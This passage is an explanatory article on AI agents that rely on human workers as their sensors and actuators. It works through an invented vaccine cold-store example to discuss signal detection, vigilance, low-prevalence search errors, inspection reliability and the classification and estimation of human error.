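# Human workers as the sensors and actuators of AI systems: reliability, perception, delay and oversight

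## What it means for a person to be a sensor or an actuator

Some AI systems make decisions about the physical world but can observe and change it only through people. For example, an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps in a multi-step task, may run a shop by sending instructions to staff, who count and move the stock. Engineers call the part of a system that observes the world a sensor, such as a thermometer, and the part that acts on it an actuator, such as a motor. In these AI systems, people do both jobs. How well the system works therefore depends on what people see and fail to see, how exactly and quickly they carry out instructions, and what they do when an instruction looks wrong.

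In an invented case, an AI agent manages a cold store for vaccines, which have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. It has no camera and no connection to the refrigerators, so it works through a single worker. In the morning it messages her to inspect the trays on the top shelf and read the thermometer. She replies that tray 14 has a cracked vial and that the thermometer shows 9 °C. The agent then tells her to discard tray 14 and move the others to the second refrigerator, which she does. An hour later it asks her for a new reading.

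### The parts of a loop

This repeated cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result is a loop. The controller is the part that decides, here the AI agent. Feedback is the result of an action when it returns to the controller, which can use it in the next decision. Here the later reading is feedback, and without it the agent could not tell whether the move had helped. The course slides of Hanover College's *PSY/CS330 Human Factors* (2001) use three more terms: the reference is the goal state (2 to 8 °C), the comparator works out how far the actual state is from it, and a disturbance is any outside influence, such as a door someone left open.

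*An outlook on physical and virtual sensors for a socially interactive internet* defines a sensor as an entity that retrieves the state of an object and passes the data to a processing unit, and an actuator as an entity that receives commands from such a unit and executes an action. "Entity" covers a worker as well as a probe, so neither term requires a machine. Similarly, whether a person, a computer or both make the decisions, Hollnagel and Lind define the control problem in terms of a process with inputs that the decision-maker can manipulate and outputs that give information about its state.

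Still, when a person fills these roles, the agent learns the state of the store only from what the person reports, and it can move a tray only by asking the person to do it. In the cold store, the same person does both jobs. If she discards tray 41 thinking it is tray 14, she will next report that tray 14 is gone, so the feedback that should expose her mistake will make the action look correct.

### Four roles

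A person can do more in a loop than observe and act, so it helps to separate four roles. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | In the cold store | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Observes and reports | Inspects trays, reads the thermometer | The agent decides on old information, or none |
| Actuator | Carries out a decision | Discards or moves trays | The decision remains a message |
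| Approver | Accepts or rejects a single decision before it takes effect | Confirms that a whole batch may go in the bin | The decision waits |
| Overseer | Watches the loop from outside and may stop or correct it | Reads the agent's log and can switch the agent off | The loop carries on |

An actuator or an approver who does not act holds up a decision, but only the approver has the right to do so. An overseer's silence, however, looks the same as consent, so an organisation can leave the role empty for a long time before anyone notices.

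One worker may hold several of these roles, and in a small operation she probably will. The cold-store worker is a sensor at nine o'clock and an actuator ten minutes later. If the agent must ask her before it throws out a batch, she is also an approver. Her employer could also make her the overseer, but she could do only part of that job. She can check the agent's decisions, but much of what an overseer should check is her own reports.

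*A Conceptual Reference Model for Human as a Service Provider* (Ignatius and Bahsoon, 2021) instead lists sensing, processing, actuating and adaptation as services that people can provide to a cyber-physical system, meaning one that joins computers to physical processes. Processing means contributing human knowledge and intuition to a decision. In the cold store, the agent does most of the processing and leaves approval to a person. Adaptation combines the other three services: people may decide that the system needs to change, choose how, and help to change it. The paper also notes that people and machines can provide services to each other. For example, a bomb-disposal technician may need a robot to cut a cable, and the robot may need the bomb squad to decide which cable.

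### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand goes by position. A person is in the loop if the loop cannot complete a cycle without her, on the loop if it runs without her while she watches and can step in, and out of the loop if it runs without her and she cannot. Sensors, actuators and approvers are in the loop; overseers are on it. The home thermostat, which the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) uses as an example of a controller that an operator can adjust, puts the householder on the loop: she sets the temperature and leaves the device to run. For people out of the loop, Crowley, Curry and Breslin (2016), in *Citizen Actuation for Smart Environments*, point to office buildings where a central system runs the heating and opens the windows, and the occupants have no say. (Researchers on automation also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is formally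 in charge but has lost track of what the system is doing.)

The phrase "human in the loop" describes a person's position in a system, but people often take it to mean that the person has authority. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of factory systems, describes a supervisory version of human-in-the-loop work in which the software recommends and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute. The cold-store worker is at least as deeply in her loop as that operator, since nothing happens without her, yet she may have no authority over any decision. A company could truthfully say that either arrangement has a human in the loop. Human-in-the-loop design, as a discipline, requires the designer to give the person a defined part and to take account of both her limits and her authority.

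The phrase has two other uses that are easily confused with these roles. Machine-learning engineers often use it for people who label training data, such as by marking which of ten thousand photographs show a cracked vial. A labeller's mistake goes into the model and may slightly affect every later decision, while a sensor's mistake about tray 14 affects the decision about that tray. The roles can overlap, because an employer can store the worker's daily reports and retrain the agent on them. Pereira and colleagues describe factory systems that use operators' feedback on a diagnosis both as a report and as training data.

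The other use covers systems that measure the people themselves. Nunes, Zhang and Sá Silva (2015), in *A Survey on Human-in-the-Loop Applications Towards an Internet of All*, call for controls that consider human intents, emotions and psychological states, which the system infers from sensor data. Factory research is most advanced on fatigue. In one study that Pereira and colleagues review, models predicted physical fatigue in 43 workers in a working factory from wearable-sensor data on heart signals, skin temperature and motion, though models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that closes the loop by connecting live estimates of a worker's state to scheduling decisions and to the worker's own feedback.

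Ignatius and Bahsoon would count someone who lets a system record her behaviour as a passive kind of sensor. That seems to stretch the word too far, because she is part of what the system observes, like a patient whose temperature is being taken.

### Hard cases

These definitions are harder to apply to a driver who follows a route app than to a worker in a cold store. In the loop that sets the route, the app is the controller and the driver is the actuator. The driver is also the controller of a faster loop that operates the car, with her eyes as sensor and her hands and feet as actuators, and the app has no part in that loop. A person's role therefore depends on which loop is being described. The driver can become a sensor too, if she reports an accident through an app such as Waze, which *A Survey on Social-Physical Sensing* (Rashid, Wei and Wang, 2021) gives as an example of crowdsensing,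 the collection of observations from many participants. If she misses a turn, the app can plan a new route because the phone's satellite positioning shows where she is without relying on her, a second source of information that the cold-store agent lacks.

A radiologist who reads scans with the help of AI is, at least on paper, a controller rather than a sensor or actuator in the sense meant here. She makes the diagnosis, and the software, which marks suspicious areas, is closer to an instrument. A small change of procedure can change her role. She becomes an approver if the software writes the report and she signs it, or an overseer if its report stands unless she objects. She can also drift from controller to approver without any change of procedure, by agreeing with the marks every time.

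The line between human and physical sensing blurs when an app pays a gig worker to photograph a supermarket shelf. Rashid and colleagues note a similar case, an air-quality app that collects people's reports but also relies on physical sensors once it uses their pictures of the sky or their phones' location data. A reasonable test is who or what makes the judgement about the world. If the worker types "three cartons left", she is the sensor. If she sends a photograph and software counts the cartons, the camera is the sensor and she is the actuator who points it. A person who counts can miscount, while a person who points a camera can photograph the wrong shelf or leave a carton hidden behind another. Giving the cold-store worker a camera would therefore keep her in the observing half of the loop, but exchange one set of human errors for another and add the errors of the software that reads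 the picture.

The hardest case is a nurse who may refuse an order. In Ignatius and Bahsoon's everyday example of a human actuator, a nurse responds to an emergency signal from a patient's room by going there and taking the necessary actions. Even here the nurse does more than actuate, because she works out which actions are necessary. If she is ordered to give a dose that she believes is dangerous and she refuses, is she still an actuator?

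A worker who refuses an instruction still seems to count as an actuator, because the word describes her place in the loop and doesn't imply obedience. Ignatius and Bahsoon stress that people can decide to stop working or to do the work differently. In citizen actuation, as Crowley and colleagues define it, a person serves as "the mechanism by which a control system acts upon the environment", but may ignore a request. Because people, unlike valves, can refuse, the researchers studied how to choose whom to ask. They showed survey participants ten Twitter profiles and asked how likely each account holder was to do a small task, such as closing a window or posting a picture. The survey was completed by 92 people, and average ratings ranged from 2.76 to 4.16 on a five-point scale. These ratings are opinions about strangers' compliance, and nobody checked them against behaviour.

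### Where the idea comes from

Two papers by the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, published in 1947 and 1948 after his death, treat the human operator as part of a control system. They are subtitled "The operator as an engineering system" and "Man as an element in a control system". Husbands and Holland, in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (2012), place him beside Alan Turing as a particularly important figure in early British cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Engineers took up his approach. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three equal phases, the second of which centred on models of the entire closed loop, including the operator.

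In most of those systems, the person was in charge. As Licklider wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the human operator supplied the initiative and the direction, and the mechanical parts were extensions of the human. In the cold store, the roles are reversed, and the AI system directs the worker.

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the 1951 report *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* and wrote it with nine colleagues. It considers how to divide air traffic control work between people and machines, and it contains the list now named after him, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people appear to surpass the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information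 for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines appear to surpass people at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Critics have attacked the list for decades. Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, reject the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", and argue that designers should ask how people and machines can work as a team. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over the jobs they do better than people. Many readers have been less cautious than the 1951 text, which states that "we cannot foresee what machines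 can be built to do in the future".

The caution was wise, because in the cold store the agent handles the recall and judgement that the list assigned to people, while the worker handles the repetitive routine that it assigned to machines. She carries trays because a robot for one small store would cost too much, not because she does it better than a machine. Crowley and colleagues make a similar case for human actuators, who can save an owner from retrofitting an old building. The 1951 report allowed that economic considerations might affect the division of labour, and in the cold store they decide it.

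With the internet, writers again began to describe people as sensors. In 2007 the geographer Michael Goodchild used the phrase "citizens as sensors" for volunteers who contribute to online maps. Crowley and colleagues objected that such reporting rarely forms a complete feedback system, because people publish what they see and nothing follows. They proposed citizen actuation to close the loop. In *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control* (2013), Munir, Stankovic and colleagues listed three things control engineers lacked: an understanding of the full range of human-in-the-loop controls, methods for deriving models of human behaviour, and a way to build those models into the formal theory of feedback. In 2015 Nunes, Zhang and Sá Silva complained that most systems still treated the human as an external and unpredictable element. The terms have not settled since. In *Review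 of Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems (HiLCPS)* (2019), Tehrani, Wang and Wang found that the literature did not clearly identify which roles people should take.

### Numbers for the cold store

If we describe a person as a component, we will want numbers for her, as an engineer would for a thermometer. The numbers below for the cold store are illustrative and don't come from any real store or worker.

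- Damaged trays make up 2% of all trays.
- The worker's hit rate is 85%: of every 100 damaged trays, she reports 85 and passes over 15.
- Her false-alarm rate is 3%: of every 100 sound trays, she wrongly reports 3 as damaged.
- Each instruction takes ten steps to carry out, such as opening the right refrigerator, finding the shelf and reading the label.
- Her human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, is 0.01 per step.

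Fixed values like these make calculation possible but leave out how workers vary and correct themselves. Pereira and colleagues criticise production planning for what they call the worker-as-resource assumption, which gives every worker a constant rate of work and treats fatigue and stress as noise. In the foreword to the 1951 report, one of its reviewers similarly warns that a person's output is not always simply a function of the input. The foreword also quotes an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook on the worker considered purely as a tool, who would rank above all other tools because he has "the immeasurable advantage of being an instrument who observes and corrects himself". The five numbers don't measure this advantage. For example, a worker with an error probability of 0.01 per step may also be the only part of the loop able to notice that the agent has told her to move the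 vaccines into a refrigerator with no power.

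## Observing and reporting: how reliable a person is as a sensor

When the cold-store worker inspects a tray, there are four possible outcomes. Reporting a damaged tray is a hit, and passing it as sound is a miss. Reporting a sound tray as damaged is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. With the illustrative numbers (2% of trays damaged, a hit rate of 85%, a false-alarm rate of 3%), she classifies 96.8% of trays correctly. A worker who reported every tray as sound without checking would classify 98% correctly but miss every damaged one.

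### Signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how willing she is to say yes.

Suppose every tray gives the worker some evidence of damage, such as a glint along the glass or a wet patch on the cardboard. Undamaged trays give some too, because a scratch can look like a crack. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the amount of evidence from undamaged trays follows a bell curve, and the amount from damaged trays follows a second bell curve of the same width, centered higher on the scale. The worker reports any tray whose evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the peaks.

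Her two rates are enough to locate everything. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.03) is about −1.88. She reports only 3% of sound trays, so her threshold must lie 1.88 standard deviations above the peak for sound trays. She reports 85% of damaged trays, so it must also lie 1.04 below the peak for damaged ones. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

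d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.04 + 1.88 ≈ 2.9

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)] = −0.5(1.04 − 1.88) ≈ 0.4

A criterion of zero would favour neither answer. Hers is positive, which means that she leans towards passing a tray when she is unsure.

Different changes affect d′ and the criterion, c. Better lighting could raise d′, which would increase hits and reduce false alarms. An instruction to report anything doubtful moves only c. If it lowered her criterion to zero, she would catch about 93% of damaged trays and wrongly report about 7% of sound ones. Among 10,000 trays, she would find roughly 16 more damaged ones and raise roughly 415 more false alarms.

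### What a report is worth

The agent needs the probability that tray 14 is damaged, given that the worker has reported it as damaged. Bayes' rule gives this probability from her two rates and how common damage is.

P(damaged, given a report) = (0.85 × 0.02) / (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.37

The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 illustrative trays.

| | She reports it | She passes it | Total |
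|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Sound | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

Of the 464 trays she reports, only 170 are damaged, or about 37%. Of the 9,536 she passes, 30 are damaged, or about 0.3%. Her reports are very informative but not conclusive, since they change the agent's estimate of the chance of damage from 2% to either 37% or 0.3%.

An agent that treats each report as a fact will discard 294 sound trays to get rid of 170 damaged ones. Discarding a tray that has a 37% chance of being damaged still makes sense if passing a damaged tray would do more than about 1.7 times as much harm as discarding a sound one, and with vaccines it probably would. But an agent that has recorded "damaged" as a fact has no reason to ask for a closer inspection, even though one that settled the question would be worth up to 63% of the value of a tray.

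The agent will also record damage on 4.6% of trays, more than twice the true rate, and may blame a supplier for it. If it has her error rates, it can correct the figure by subtracting her false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between her detection and false-alarm rates: (4.64% − 3%) / (85% − 3%) = 2%. She also misses some damaged trays, so if the agent ships 50 trays that she has passed, the chance that at least one is damaged is about 15%, assuming her misses are independent.

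All of this depends on how common damage is. If a rough delivery raised the damage rate to 20%, her reports would be correct 88% of the time, but nearly 4% of the trays she passed would be damaged. If the rate fell to 0.2%, only about 5% of her reports would be correct. These figures assume that her hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same while conditions change, and a good deal of evidence suggests they wouldn't.

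### Watching for a long time

A person's reliability as a sensor depends partly on how long she has been watching. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* traces the systematic study of this problem to Norman Mackworth, who noticed during the Second World War that radar operators detected less as a watch went on. In his experiments, published in 1948, people monitored a simulated radar-type display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists nuclear plant operation, security-camera monitoring and baggage screening among the jobs in which researchers have since found this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. It appears even when people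 are allowed to check and correct their answers.

Nobody has settled why people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. One explanation is that watching is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention. Another is that the work is so dull that the mind drifts and responses become automatic. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a paper on brain stimulation, describes how to test these explanations against each other by changing how demanding the task is. If attention runs out, performance should fall more steeply on a harder task. Several experiments have found this, with a still steeper fall in people short of sleep. If boredom is the cause, an easier task should make the decline worse. People who report more mindlessness also do worse on tasks with infrequent targets, which supports the boredom explanation.

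*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early boredom theories, which blamed falling arousal, could not explain why people find vigilance tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind-wandering avoid that objection. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which accuracy fell further when participants had to hold locations in memory, which fits the depletion account better. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as a central open problem after more than 75 years of work. The disagreement makes it harder for employers to choose a remedy, because depletion suggests making the job lighter, while boredom suggests giving the worker more to do.

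In most vigilance experiments, the signal appears briefly and then vanishes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that screening work differs because the image stays in view until the person moves on. When a worker inspects vials in a cold store, a crack likewise stays visible while they look. The vigilance decrement should therefore matter less for a ten-minute inspection than for an instruction such as "keep an eye on the temperature display this morning and tell me if it goes above 8". An agent could easily send the second kind of message without its designer having thought about vigilance.

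### Looking for something rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did. An employer who measured the cold-store worker's hit rate on a training set in which half the trays were damaged could therefore badly overestimate the worker's hit rate on the job if damage is rare there.

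*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis so far. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which targets were rare and one in which they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say that one was present, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices.

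The size of that shift is somewhat uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, as publication bias would produce, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to include. The direction of the shift looks much more certain. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, so the cold store's 2% is within the range that researchers have studied most.

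Suppose rarity raised the worker's criterion from 0.4 to 1.0 while her sensitivity (d′) stayed at 2.9. According to the theory from earlier in this section, her hit rate would fall from 85% to about 68% and her false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.7%. About two-thirds of her reports would be correct, up from 37%, so she would look like a better sensor to anyone who checked only the trays she reported. But the share of damaged trays among those she passed would double, to about 0.7%.

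This behaviour is partly rational. With 2% of trays damaged, an inspector who wanted to make the fewest total errors should set her criterion at about 1.3, and would then miss 45% of damaged trays. That is unacceptable because the two kinds of error are not equally serious. The worker's actual criterion of 0.4 would be best if missing a damaged tray were about 14 times as serious as wrongly reporting a sound one. She can't be expected to find that setting unless someone has told her how serious each error is.

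In the comparisons that Caruso and colleagues analysed, telling people after every trial whether they were right was associated with a larger shift toward reporting nothing, presumably because people who repeatedly hear "correct, nothing there" learn to expect nothing. In some tasks the shift disappeared without feedback. In one study of road hazards, for example, people missed more of the rare hazards only when they were getting feedback. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate the effect for workplaces where nobody finds out what they missed, which probably include a one-person cold store.

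People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare, so a changed criterion doesn't explain every miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for rare letters. In the ordinary condition the students found 68% of the targets. On 17.8% of the trials with a target they never looked at it, which accounts for more than half of their misses. This suggests that the agent should ask the worker which shelves she has checked, as well as what she found.

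### Looking for something else

People also miss things in plain view because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known test of this on experts, *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 images, with about ten nodules per scan. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan. It was 48 times the size of the average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and 12 of them looked straight at it.

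There is only weak evidence that experience protects people from missing unexpected things. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected item. The confidence interval was wide enough to include no benefit, or even some harm. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They attributed this to expertise, since the analysts had learned to filter out whatever was irrelevant to the match.

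These studies don't give a miss rate for the cold store, because each participant meets a single bizarre item once, and the item usually has nothing to do with the job. The way researchers count misses can also inflate the figures. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a later study in which only 34 of 699 anaesthesiologists and residents reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. But the researchers only asked, at the end of an online survey, whether anyone had comments on the last case, so some people may have noticed something odd and not bothered to mention it.

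A person looking for one thing can miss another. Radiologists call abnormalities they weren't looking for incidental findings, and *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who misses a broken rib while looking for pneumonia. Similarly, a worker whom the agent has asked about cracked vials could fail to notice a puddle under the compressor, even if she looks at it.

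### Inspection in factories

Factory inspectors face several of these problems at once: long shifts, rare defects and a fixed list of faults. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, summarises about a century of research on inspection, including See's 2012 review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have error rates as low as 1 in 1,000, but most inspection tasks are more complex and typically have error rates of 20% to 30%. Misses are much more common than false alarms. For liquid penetrant testing, where an inspector looks for dye that has seeped into surface cracks, the paper cites recent studies that found detection rates of only around 50%.

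The cold-store worker's illustrative miss rate of 15% is, if anything, low compared with these figures. But the 20% to 30% range goes back to a 1975 book and covers many different products, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate for any particular job.

See and colleagues divide the difficult part of inspection into searching for a possible defect and deciding whether it is one. Searching is the part people are least likely to do well. Inspectors tend to miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. Employers also can't easily identify good inspectors in advance. Studies of more than 1,000 airport screeners found large differences between individuals, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

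They also criticise engineers who design a product and its inspection procedure together on the assumption that inspectors will be 100% accurate. An AI agent relies on the same assumption whenever it records a worker's reply as fact.

### From seeing to reporting

The agent receives only what the worker types, which can differ from what she saw even when she saw it correctly.

Rounding is the most innocent case. If the thermometer shows 8.4 °C and she types 8, she reports a refrigerator that is too warm as just within its 8 °C limit. A report of "8" could stand for anything from 7.5 to 8.5, and half of that range is above the limit. The agent can avoid the problem by asking for the reading exactly as displayed.

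Guessing or entering a reading without looking is worse, because the reply looks exactly like an honest one. Suppose the worker skips one tray in ten and reports it as fine. Her hit rate falls from 85% to 76.5% and her false-alarm rate from 3% to 2.7%. Her d′, computed from those rates, falls from 2.9 to 2.6, and someone might conclude that she needed better lighting. Signal detection theory can't distinguish poor eyesight from skipped trays, because it uses only the answers. The pattern and timing of replies reveal more. A refrigerator that is opened all day doesn't stay at exactly 4.0 °C for two weeks, so a log showing that is suspect. A worker who replies eight seconds after being asked to inspect forty trays probably didn't inspect them.

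Social factors can also distort reports. Rashid and colleagues warn that people who serve as sensors may let their personal views influence what they report, and may report what others told them as if they had seen it themselves. If two workers discuss what they saw before replying, the agent receives something closer to one independent observation than two.

The agent's questions also influence what a worker notices, and they are the influence its designers control most directly. Drew concluded from the gorilla study that what we tell professional searchers to look for partly determines what they see, as he told NPR (Spiegel, 2013). "Is any vial on the top shelf cracked?" directs attention to cracks and away from everything else. A broader question such as "Is anything wrong?" has a different drawback, because vague targets are easier to miss. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in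 Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports experiments in which people missed targets defined only by category more often than specific ones. A sensible compromise is for the agent to name the two or three most likely faults, then ask separately whether the worker noticed anything else. The agent should also avoid telling the worker what it expects to find, since people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion.

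### What reduces the errors

Airports already test screeners through threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a picture of a fictitious weapon to the image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted items also help people find real ones.

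In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a T. They also completed 50 added trials with feedback. About half the students had a T in every added trial, and the rest had one in 50% of them. Both versions raised the hit rate on the real trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every added target was a T, students got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that students improved because they looked first at items that resembled the added target, not because they inspected more items. Their hit rate rose from 68% to about 76%. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did little.

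In the cold store, planted cracked vials would probably help the worker find cracked vials but not leaking seals, unless she met planted leaking seals too. It is also unclear whether the method works as well outside the laboratory, where targets are less uniform than the letter T. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

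Planted items would be useful for measuring the worker's hit rate even if they did nothing to improve detection. Most real misses are never reported to the agent, but it has a record of which test trays were damaged. A precise estimate takes many trays, though. If the true hit rate is 85%, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 20 test trays and still nearly 4 with 100. Someone other than the worker would have to plant the trays, because the agent has no hands and the worker would recognize any she planted herself. That person would also have to make sure that no test tray reached a clinic.

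The meta-analysis found that accurate feedback after each trial can make rare targets harder to detect. Misleading feedback works better, and experimenters have improved detection by telling participants that they had missed targets that were never there. Few employers should want to copy this, because a worker who finds out will have good reason to ignore later feedback. Rewards don't require deception, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards reduced the disadvantage of rare targets.

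Several other remedies did poorly in the experiments that Becker and colleagues review. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at neither reduced the effect nor made them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection overall but left the effect in place. The effect disappeared completely when participants were told to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. But this instruction produces a false alarm on every trial without a target, and the effect came back when researchers added a second step in which the same person decided whether the chosen item really was a target. It seems worth testing a version in which an agent asks the worker to photograph the worst-looking tray on each shelf and leaves the second decision to someone else.

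There is much more advice than evidence on breaks and rotation. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection, which is hard to reconcile with Mackworth's finding of a marked decline within 30 minutes. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends short mental breaks, checklists and fewer phone interruptions for radiologists. Shorter periods of watching are a reasonable precaution under either theory of the vigilance decrement, because they limit both the drain on attention and the boredom. Changing how the work is done may also help. After one factory introduced a fixed viewing sequence, switched to less glaring inspection templates and reduced the use of magnifying glasses, fewer defects reached its customers, according to a summary in *Sample records for visual inspection process*. The factory made these changes together, so it is unclear which of them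 helped.

The most direct remedy is to stop relying on the report alone. Rashid and colleagues describe systems that send a drone with a camera and thermal scanner to check a fire reported on social media, then use the result to filter out unreliable reporters. In the cold store, the worker could photograph the thermometer, which would deal with rounding and guessing. A thermometer that sends its own readings would be better still, because it would also remove the need for the worker to stay vigilant.

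Photographs are more useful for catching sound trays reported as damaged than for catching damaged trays passed as sound. If the agent asks for a picture of every tray the worker reports, it needs 464 pictures per 10,000 trays and, if the pictures are clear, could save most of the 294 sound trays it would otherwise discard. None of those pictures will show the 30 damaged trays she passed. To find those, the agent would have to ask for pictures of trays she called sound, and on the illustrative numbers it would need about 318 pictures for each damaged tray it found.

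## Carrying out actions: how often people make errors and how the errors add up

Suppose the worker has reported tray 14 correctly and the agent has rightly decided to discard it. She can still make a mistake in carrying out the instruction. She might pick up tray 41, or put tray 14 down to answer the phone and forget about it.

### Kinds of error

The usual terms for human error come from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason and the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Which term applies depends on whether the person's plan was right and whether she did what she planned.

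| Type | What goes wrong | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan is right but the action is wrong | She means to take tray 14 and picks up tray 41 |
| Lapse | The plan is right but she forgets part of it | She puts tray 14 down to answer the phone and never discards it |
| Mistake | She does what she planned, but the plan is wrong | She puts warm vaccines in the freezer, believing that this will save them |
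| Violation | She departs from the instruction on purpose | She doesn't read the label because tray 14 is always in the same place |

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies lapses, like mistakes, as errors of planning, whereas Reason treated lapses as failures to carry out a sound plan.

Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people work. At the skill level they run through practised routines with little attention, at the rule level they apply a known rule to a familiar situation, and at the knowledge level they work out what to do. Slips and lapses happen mostly at the skill level, so experience doesn't eliminate them. More training could stop the worker from freezing vaccines, but it would do little to stop her from confusing 14 with 41.

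When an AI agent does the planning, the agent makes many of the mistakes. If it tells a worker to freeze vaccines that freezing destroys, she can carry out every step correctly and still ruin the stock. An analyst who counted only her execution errors would record the task as a success.

Xiao and colleagues credit Alan Swain with another distinction, between omission (failing to do something required) and commission (doing something wrong or unnecessary). An omission leaves tray 14 on the shelf, where someone may find it. Taking tray 41 instead also leaves tray 14 on the shelf, and it destroys a sound tray.

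### Counting errors

A human error probability depends on what the analyst counts as an opportunity for error. If a worker handles 100 trays in ten steps each and makes one error, the error rate is 0.01 per tray but 0.001 per step. Readers therefore need to know which unit a published error rate uses before they can interpret it.

Low error rates are also hard to measure. A worker with an error probability of 0.01 per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, in which case the observed error rate would be zero. The problem is worse in nuclear power, where analysts want to know how often a crew would fail in an accident that almost never happens, so engineers developed methods for estimating error probabilities without observing many errors.

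### Three methods of estimation

All three methods below start from a nominal error rate, the rate under ordinary conditions, and adjust it for performance-shaping factors such as time pressure, training and interface design.

The oldest method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and his colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed it for nuclear weapons assembly and later adapted it to power plants. The laboratory's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* became its standard text. THERP is thorough but slow because the analyst breaks a task into steps and assesses each one. She draws a tree that branches at each step into success and failure, then looks up a nominal error probability for each step and adjusts it for the conditions. She also allows for dependence between steps and for the chance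 that someone corrects an error.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) needs less work. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, then identifies the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what share of it applies:

multiplier = (maximum − 1) × share + 1

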